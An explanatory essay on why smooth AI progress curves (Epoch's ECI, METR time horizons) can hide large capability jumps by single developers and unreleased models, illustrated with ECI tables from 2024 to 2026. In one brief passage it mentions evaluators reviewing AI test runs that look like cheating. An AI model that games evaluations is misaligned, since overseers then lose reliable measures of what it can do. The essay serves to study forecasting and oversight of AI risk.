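# Model generations and unreleased AI models behind smooth progress curves

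## How AI progress is measured and how a new model comes to exist

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advance AI by building models, which are large neural networks that a developer trains at great expense and then sells access to or uses itself. These companies release better models several times a year. Research groups test the models and plot the best scores over time, producing a curve that rises with little visible interruption.

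That curve pools the work of many developers and leaves out models that outsiders cannot test. Within a single company, progress comes in steps. The best model stays the same for a while, then a better one replaces it, and the company's staff can use the replacement before any customer does. Anyone using the curve to judge the risk from the next model first needs to know what the curve includes.

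### From training run to release

A new model starts with pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text, code and images through a neural network, usually for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until the network is good at predicting what comes next in the material. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant.

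Post-training turns this raw predictor into something people can use. It includes showing the network examples of good answers, as well as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. This method suits tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to skills such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

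AI models can clearly improve without a bigger pretraining run. In late 2024, developers began to release "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. According to *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, these models arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning in post-training and more computing power used for each answer.

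In practice, testing overlaps with training. Developers check what the model can do and whether they can safely release it, and they sometimes let outside groups test it too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It connects the model to software that gives it tools, tries it on a small set of tasks, then runs it six times on every task in a larger set. People review the runs that look like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

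Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff start using the model for real work, such as writing code or running experiments. The term applies whether or not the company ever releases the model. The company may then release it to selected customers, and later to anyone who signs up. Some models skip a stage, and some are never released.

Progress charts show only a model's release date. If a model finishes training in March, goes to staff in April and reaches customers in July, it is plotted at July. METR publishes an estimate once a model is public and the estimate is reliable enough, and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Charts can also differ in which of a company's models they include. METR added an entry marked "early" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026. The table behind Epoch AI's trend line, with data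 up to September, has no row for that model, and the only Anthropic record it lists for 2026 is Claude Fable 5, with a release date of 9 June.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. No single benchmark can measure progress for long, because it can't distinguish between models when it is so hard that they all score near zero or so easy that they all score near full marks. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within one to three years.

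Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching benchmarks together. Where the same models have taken two tests, their results show how much harder one test is than the other, and a chain of such overlaps links models that never sat the same test. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

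score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known results at once, 1,324 of them in the original paper. Release dates play no part in the fit, so if the capability numbers rise evenly over time, the method has not forced them to.

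Epoch AI rescales these capability numbers and publishes them as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point difference is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The same gain in ECI can raise a benchmark score by different amounts, depending on where on the scale it occurs. In the data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the model at ECI 130 solved about 1% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and the model at 150 solved about 25%. Putting those two results into the formula gives roughly 90% at 170. The first 20-point gain therefore raised the score by about 24 percentage points, and the second would raise it by about 65.

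Every score has a margin of error. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The intervals overlap, so nobody can say with much confidence which model is more capable. At the recent average of 14 points a year, an interval more than six points wide covers over five months of progress, which makes a single advance hard to measure. Old scores also change, because Epoch refits the whole scale as results come in. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an early dataset and 147 in the one from September 2026.

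The bigger simplification is using a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge cannot capture what a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, which inflates its score.

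Anthropic runs its own version, the AECI, which includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, few links connect the internal and public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

### The time horizon

METR's measure has a unit that people can picture. Its researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model that gives its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For any other success rate p, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

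horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If β is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, 3 hours. If β is 0.5, it is one sixteenth, or 45 minutes. A headline figure in hours thus depends heavily on how much reliability the reader wants.

The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The AI typically works several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

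Progress in the time horizon is counted in doublings, so a constant rate of progress means exponential growth in hours. After each doubling, a model has an even chance of completing tasks twice as long as before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. When the ECI began, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling.

Some doublings are harder than others, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

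The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error of plausible size could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are the biggest problem, because there are few of them and METR has often had to estimate how long people need to complete them. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

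Its November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one result from the new tasks, reported by Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

A horizon is also a poor guide to how long a job an AI can be given at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google report about real tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap is expected because METR's tasks, unlike most office work, are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. The measure is more reliable for comparing one model with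 the next, which is what matters here.

### Frontier, generation and step

The frontier at a given date is the best score any model has reached by then. The public frontier counts only released models, and it is what the charts show. It cannot fall, and it rises only when a release sets a record. A generation is a new model that clearly improves on its developer's previous best, usually because of a new or much larger training run. The step is the new model's gain in measured ability over that previous best.

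A developer's new model can score much higher than its previous one without raising the public frontier. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has an ECI of 150.0, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later in February 2026, has 155.0. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.1 in December, so Opus 4.6 did not set a record on this scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex raised the public frontier to 156.2 on the day Opus 4.6 was released.

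### Three meanings of "smooth"

People who call AI progress smooth may mean that its average rate is steady, that each new model is only slightly better than the one before, or that nobody is surprised by it. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false.

Two hypothetical developers both start with a model at ECI 150. The monthly developer releases a model every month, each one point better than the last. The yearly developer releases one model a year, each 12 points better than the last.

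| Month | Monthly developer's best model | Yearly developer's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 12 | 162 | 162 |
| 13 | 163 | 162 |
| 18 | 168 | 162 |
| 23 | 173 | 162 |
| 24 | 174 | 174 |

Suppose two developers each gain 12 points a year, one by releasing a model every month and the other by releasing one every year. On a chart that plots only releases, the yearly developer's models lie on a straight line. Suppose also that models at 163 or above can fail in serious but fixable ways, and that models at 168 or above can fail in ways nobody can fix. The monthly developer releases five models from 163 to 167 and has five months to learn from them. The yearly developer goes from 162 to 174 and never has a model in that range. If its staff use the new model for three months before release, a model at 174 is already in use while the latest release on the chart is still at 162.

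An observer who knows the yearly developer's schedule can forecast the score of 174 two years ahead. But the observer can do this without foreseeing what the model will be able to do, and the models in between are still missing.

Even a well-studied trend can bring surprises. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted how far the longest time horizon would rise by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that Opus 4.6 came out only weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth forecast for the whole year. Some of the jump may be noise, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

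The size of the steps between models matters most because it affects how much developers can learn from failures they can still correct. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. Some writers hold that this will not work for the first AI able to cause irreversible harm, which developers must handle correctly the first time because nobody could correct a failure afterward. Developers would get more practice beforehand if they reached that point through a series of slightly weaker models, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects, than if they reached it with little warning, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky fears. The dangerous range is the span of ability between models whose failures are serious but correctable and models whose failures could not be corrected. The question is whether one training run, or one unreleased model, could take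 a developer across this whole range without a visible change in the industry curve.

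## How separate releases add up to a smooth industry curve

An industry curve can rise in small increments even when every company behind it improves in large ones. This only requires that several developers be at about the same level and release their models at different times.

### The arithmetic of staggered releases

Suppose N developers progress equally fast. Each gains S points every T months, and the releases are evenly spaced, so that one of the companies brings out a model every T/N months. Suppose also that the companies are level, in the sense that a model's score depends only on when it comes out. Each new model then beats the last one, which a different company released T/N months earlier, by

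(S/T) × (T/N) = S/N

So the frontier rises S/N points every T/N months. Its average speed is still S/T points per month, the same as each developer's. Adding developers makes the steps smaller and more frequent but doesn't make the curve steeper.

If three developers each gain 6 points every six months, the record might rise every two months, from 150 to 152, 154 and then 156. The developer that made the model at 150 also made the one at 156, but it never had a model at 152 or 154. Those came from the other two developers.

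Real companies don't space their releases evenly. Each rise in the record equals S/T times the wait since the previous release, so uneven waits produce uneven rises. If the three companies release in three consecutive months and then nobody releases for four months, the record goes up by 1, 1 and 4 points. If they all release on the same day, it goes up by 6 at once and stays flat for half a year. With dates scattered at random through the cycle, the longest wait is on average

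(T/N) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

For three developers that is about 61% of the cycle, which gives a largest rise of 3.7 points instead of 2.

Later models aren't always better, although the account so far assumes they are. A company that holds a finished model back for two months doesn't improve it by waiting. A rival may release a better model in that time, and then the delayed release doesn't set a new record.

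The picture changes if one developer leads the others by L points. A rival that releases d months after the leader's latest model sets a record only if

(S/T) × d > L

If the leader in the example has a 3-point advantage, the rival that releases in month two falls one point short of the record. The rival that releases in month four beats the record by one point, and the leader raises it by another 5 in month six. If the lead is as large as a whole step, no rival sets a record and the industry's curve is the same as the leader's.

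The same is true when N falls to one. The record then rises by the full S points every T months. A line through the records has the same slope as before, so nobody could tell from the slope how many companies produced them.

### The record from September 2024 to June 2026

Epoch AI's table, built from its data of 1 September 2026, lists scores and release dates for every major developer, so it can be used to test this arithmetic. OpenAI's o1-mini held the record at 136.6 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held it at 162.5 in June 2026. The record rose twelve times from o1-mini's score to Claude Fable 5's, by an average of 2.2 points every 53 days.

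| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Rise in the record | Gain on the developer's own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
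| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

These averages are close to those in the invented case of three developers. Google's two entries also fit the arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.4 points above Google's previous best, but it raised the industry record by only 2.0 because OpenAI had already made most of that gain. Gemini 3 Pro was 7.2 points above Google's previous best and raised the record by 2.8. Both releases would have looked ordinary to someone watching only the record.

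Anthropic's progress was even harder to see. The company raised its own best score ten times in this period, but only one of those gains raised the industry record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Anthropic's previous best by 7.5 points in February 2025 but finished just behind o1. Claude Fable 5 did set a record, beating Anthropic's previous best by 4.8 points and the industry record by 0.8. The 4.8-point figure excludes Claude Mythos Preview.

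| | Best on 12 Sept 2024 | Best on 9 June 2026 | Number of rises | Average rise | Largest rise | Points added to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 136.6 | 161.7 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 20.3 |
| Google | 127.2 | 154.6 | 7 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic | 130.0 | 162.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Industry record | 136.6 | 162.5 | 12 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 25.8 |

Of the three companies, Anthropic gained the most and added the least to the record.

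The last column also shows that developers did not contribute equally. OpenAI made nine of the twelve rises. It led for most of these 21 months and released often, so a good part of the smoothness comes from its short release cycle. If OpenAI had been the only developer, the record would have risen nine times, by 2.8 points on average. Google's two records made the curve smoother by splitting two of OpenAI's largest steps. The 4.4-point step from o1 to o3 became rises of 2.0 and 2.4, and the 4.8-point step from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro became rises of 2.8 and 2.0.

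Without OpenAI in the table, the record would have passed back and forth between Google, Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI. It would have risen 14 times by an average of 2.3 points, in steps about as small as those in the real curve, though Gemini 3 Pro alone would have added 6.1. OpenAI's frequent releases make this turn-taking between rivals hard to see in the actual record.

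Product versions also affect the curve. OpenAI's "Pro" versions of its models, which spend more computing power on each answer, account for five of the twelve rises. Without them, the record just before Claude Fable 5's release would have been GPT-5.5's 158.7, and Fable 5 would have raised it by 3.8 points instead of 0.8, even though Anthropic would have built the same model.

Meta took a much larger step without changing the industry record. Its best model's score rose 19.5 points, from 133.0 with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 to 152.6 with Muse Spark a year later. That is about 16 months of progress at the industry's pace, but the record stood at 158.6. Meta was catching up, which is presumably easier than breaking new ground because other companies have already shown what works, so its gain is weak evidence that a leader could gain 20 points in one release. But it is a clear example of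 a local crossing, where one developer passes a threshold that the industry has already passed and the industry curve doesn't move. Any thresholds between 133 and 152 were new to Meta's staff, who met them all in one release.

When a leader makes a large gain, however, the record rises by the full amount. The best example comes at the start of this period, when the record before o1-mini was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0. OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the record by 6.6 points in a day, and o1 added 6.0 three months later. At the pace of the older models, those 12.7 points would have taken about two years. No other company matched o1-mini until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

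### What the trend line adds

Some of the smoothness comes from how Epoch AI draws the trend. It takes only the models that set a record on release, plots each at its release date, and fits a straight line. The line for reasoning models covers 13 records and rises by 14 ECI points a year. No record is more than about 2.2 ECI points from the line, or roughly eight weeks of progress.

That is a close fit, but a list of records can only go up, so a rising line will fit it fairly well whatever individual companies do. More than a hundred other models in the table have no effect on the line.

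A stall doesn't affect the projected line either until a new record ends it, because only records are added to the fit. After Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, no model in the September table beat it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 in July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 161.6. The projected line kept rising, and by 27 August, after eleven weeks without a record, it stood at 165.0, which was 2.5 points above the best released model.

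In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI checked whether its choice of data mattered. In one version, it carried the best score forward to every following day, so that periods without a new record counted. In another, it drew straight lines between successive records, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. In a third, it used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held each time, so the average rate of progress doesn't seem to be a product of the method.

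Epoch AI fits one line to reasoning models and another to the models before them, so the jump to o1-mini falls between the lines and does not show up in either. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the earlier one on the day of o1-mini's release. Anyone who looks only at the reasoning era sees a steady climb and misses one of the largest jumps in the data, which came just before it.

Measurement error makes a recent record-holder's score uncertain by about two or three points in either direction, while the record typically rises by 2.2 points. The table therefore can't show whether the frontier advanced in even steps, or by nothing with one release and by four points with the next. The error also affects which models count as records. Among models of similar ability, the one whose score happens to come out too high is the most likely to set a record, and a slightly better model with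 an unlucky score is left out of the trend.

The uncertainty grows as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each interval describes a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which fix the scale and so have no uncertainty. In the September table, the interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5.

### How surprising a new record has to be

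Epoch AI draws a band around its trend line showing the 90% prediction interval for the next model to set a record. If the trend continues and the method is right, about nine in ten new records should fall within the band.

To draw the band, Epoch AI refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index. The resulting lines differ because the underlying scores are uncertain. Epoch AI then accounts for the scatter of actual records around each line, pools the results, and keeps the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The band is wider than the uncertainty about the average trend because it also covers how far a single release may fall from that trend.

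For 12 November 2026, the trend line is at 168.0 and the band runs from 164.5 to 174.1, a width of almost ten points, or eight months of progress. A company level with the trend could gain six points in one release, as much as OpenAI gained with o1, and still be inside the band. A company that started well below the trend could gain far more and still end up inside it. The band is therefore a poor way to detect large steps by single developers, and Epoch AI didn't design it for that.

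Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that same week, on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave its score as 174, compared with the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was six points above the line, at a level that the September trend would not reach until April 2027. It was still almost exactly on the upper edge of the band. Bogaart and colleagues called the jump notable and said it was larger than the trend before Astra would have predicted, but cautioned that it was a single data point.

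Which side of the band's edge the model fell on deserves little weight, because the 174 comes from Epoch AI's new method of calculating the index and the band comes from the old one. Epoch had just made the change, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but one point is enough here to put the model clearly inside or outside the band.

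Scores can drift by more than that as results come in. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November Astra was at 169. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, when the trend line was at 165.3. A score of 166 makes Astra a record roughly on trend, while 169 puts it about three months ahead, though still inside the band.

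The top of the scale also has a technical problem, which Tim H (2026) describes in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI lowers it to 99.9% before fitting. The choice of cutoff matters because, near 100%, a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in ability. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so by the formula a model needs an ECI of about 167 to score 99% on it and about 178 to score 99.9%. The effect on a final ECI should be much smaller than 11 points, because the index combines many benchmarks and Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model. But the effect is strongest for the best models, which are the ones that set records.

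The new method has the practical advantage of comparing two models directly even when their intervals overlap. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Two of the autumn releases were also large steps for their companies that did not raise the industry record. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, about nine points above the best Google model in the September table, though recalculation may explain a couple of those points. It set no record because Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were already ahead of it. Then, within about ten days of Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that it matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI, and Hong (2026) also places the two models at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra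 at real work?* OpenAI had gained about five points on its previous best, as much as Fable 5.2 had added to the record, but the industry curve shows only one rise for the two releases.

### A change that the curve did reveal

The industry curve shows a change much more clearly when most developers go through it. Epoch AI found such a change among 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set records. It compared a single straight line with two lines joined at a bend. The best fit had the bend on 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

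The evidence for a bend is fairly strong. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the version with a bend beat the single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The bend's size and date are much less certain. The speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the bend could fall between March 2023 and August 2024. METR's time horizons gave a similar result, with a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

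Epoch AI later linked the acceleration to reasoning models. The April 2026 study found it in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It found no acceleration in the fourth, which was built from a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. In the September table, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the models before them.

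The bend comes five months before the first reasoning model, probably because a fit made of two joined lines can't show a sudden jump. A rise of several points in September 2024 forces the steeper line to start earlier, so one company's jump looks like a gradual change that began before it.

Several features made this acceleration easier to detect. It roughly doubled the rate of progress, and it lasted. It also spread quickly, since DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had their own reasoning models within six months of o1-mini. Even so, Epoch AI dated it using data that run to 20 months after the estimated bend in the curve.

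A speed-up at one company, such as the one METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026, would steepen the industry curve only once that company was setting the records. A developer six points behind the leader and progressing at twice the trend rate would need about five months to catch up, and its extra progress would not raise the record until then.

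## How large one developer's step is and what sets its size

The largest single gains at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between September 2024 and June 2026 each equaled five to seven months of progress at the industry's pace, while some new models barely improved on their predecessors. A step can be large because the developer used much more computing power for training, found better methods, used more reinforcement learning, or waited longer after its last release.

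### Compute, methods and time

The effect of computing power, or compute, is clearest in pretraining. A model's loss is its average error when it predicts text it has not seen. As developers put more compute into a run, the loss falls along a regular curve known as a scaling law. A common form is

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where C is the compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants that a developer estimates from its own runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes 11% of the reducible error, and a hundred times as much removes 21%. What matters is how many times larger the new run is than the last one. An extra billion dollars of compute makes a big difference to a company that used to spend a hundred million, and a small one to a company that already spends ten billion.

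Better methods, such as cleaner data or a more efficient network design, multiply the value of the compute. A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute is worth as much as tripling the budget. If ability rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, which is a simplification, then

step = k × log₁₀(G × E)

where G is the growth in compute since the last run, E is the gain in efficiency, and k is the number of points that a tenfold increase is worth. Suppose k is 8. A developer that triples its compute and also triples its efficiency gains 7.6 points. With the extra compute alone it gains 3.8. To gain 16 points it would need a hundredfold increase in the two combined, which is hard to manage between one model and the next.

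Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this formula well, because it can teach a model to do things that barely affect how well it predicts text. Developers also had more room to scale it up, because a new method uses little compute at first, and they can increase that amount tenfold without making the whole project much more expensive.

Developers can also raise a score by spending more compute on each answer. OpenAI's "Pro" versions give a rough idea of how much this adds. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.8 above GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 above GPT-5.5. These differences are no larger than the margins of error, but the last is as big as a typical step.

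The size of a step also depends on the time between releases. At 14 points a year, a developer that releases every two months gains about 2.3 points per release, while one that releases every six months gains 7, so a large step can result from infrequent releases rather than fast research.

### GPT-4.5 and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, while the smaller o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7. GPT-4.5 therefore did not raise OpenAI's best score, despite the large increase in compute.

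The compute still improved the model. GPT-4.5 scored 8.3 points more than the best version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main non-reasoning model. Non-reasoning models were improving by 6 points a year, so this was well over a year of progress. But a newer method, reasoning, had already produced a larger gain than this bigger run of the old one, with o1 scoring 13.3 points more than the same version of GPT-4o.

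The choice of index may favour o1. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that mathematics drives much of the progress at the upper end of Epoch AI's index, and long reasoning helps a lot with mathematics. An index that gave more weight to general knowledge or writing might have put the two models closer together.

GPT-4.5's advantage over other non-reasoning models was also short-lived. In April 2025, less than seven weeks later, OpenAI released the much cheaper GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5. A developer can often match the results of a very large run soon after with a smaller model and better methods.

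The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner test of what a method can do, because it publishes its models and says how it built them. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and the reasoning model R1 followed 25 days later, in January 2025. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. Both models came from the same pretrained base, so the 6.6-point gain came from new post-training.

The same idea doesn't always produce as large a gain. Google's January 2025 reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only one point higher than the ordinary version from December. The size of the gain also depends on how well a company carries out a new method and how much compute it uses.

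### Several releases from one base model

DeepSeek kept improving its post-training. It released a new version of V3 in March 2025, which scored 137.1, and a new R1 in May, which scored 142.0. These two models and the original V3 and R1 all came from one base. If DeepSeek had released nothing between the original V3 and the May version of R1, outsiders would have seen a single step of 8.9 points. Instead, its best score rose by 6.6 points with the original R1 and by another 2.3 with the May version.

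OpenAI and Anthropic now release updates in much the same way, although they rarely disclose which models share a base. Epoch AI's table lists a new version of OpenAI's main model about every 107 days from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in May 2024. More recently, the gap between versions has been roughly half as long.

| Series | Period | New versions | Average wait | Average gain | Smallest and largest gain |
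|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Aug 2025 to Jul 2026 | 6 | 56 days | 1.8 | −0.4 and 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5 | May 2025 to Jul 2026 | 6 | 71 days | 3.1 | 1.0 and 5.5 |

These figures leave out the Pro versions and models from the companies' other product lines. The pace has continued since the summer. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, with Fable 5.1 in between. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

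Frequent releases make the average step smaller, but individual steps still vary in size. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each gained at least five points over the previous Opus model, while Opus 4.7 gained one. A developer that usually releases small updates can produce a large step when a new base model or a new method is ready.

Version numbers are little help in predicting how much a release will improve on the last one. Anthropic presented Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, as a new model, while *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the 5.2 release an upgrade. But Fable 5.2 scored 174, about eight points above Fable 5.1's October score, whereas Fable 5 had beaten Anthropic's previous best public model by only 4.8 points.

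### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a larger jump than most previous releases had brought. The jump is the best-documented recent example of a large step, and people still disagree about what caused it.

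Anthropic measured the jump on the AECI. It took the models that had raised its own best score, plotted their scores by date, and fitted two straight lines that met at a chosen model. It then divided the later line's slope by the earlier one's. With the break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

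The two answers differ so much because the later line, when it starts at Opus 4.6, covers only 61 days and one new model. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the gain would have been spread over twice the time, and the 4.28 would have been closer to 2. So the higher figure depends as much on the timing of the announcement as on the model. The size of the jump is easier to interpret. Todd reads Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in two.

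The size of the upward bend in the progress curve is uncertain, partly because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to test the result, the bend remained but its size varied a lot. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty.

Outside testers also saw a clear improvement. One group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. It found four of them, while Opus 4.6 found two. The group estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. But the problem suited AI well, because the model could quickly check whether an idea had worked.

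METR's time horizon estimates are too uncertain to show whether the step was large or small. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version at no less than 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval falls entirely within the one for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The result at 80% success is more useful, because METR has more tasks of the relevant length. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, gives it as 3 hours 6 minutes, about three times the one hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6. If 80% horizons double every 131 days, as 50% horizons have since 2023, a tripling takes about seven months. That is similar to the step on the AECI, though both horizons have wide margins of error.

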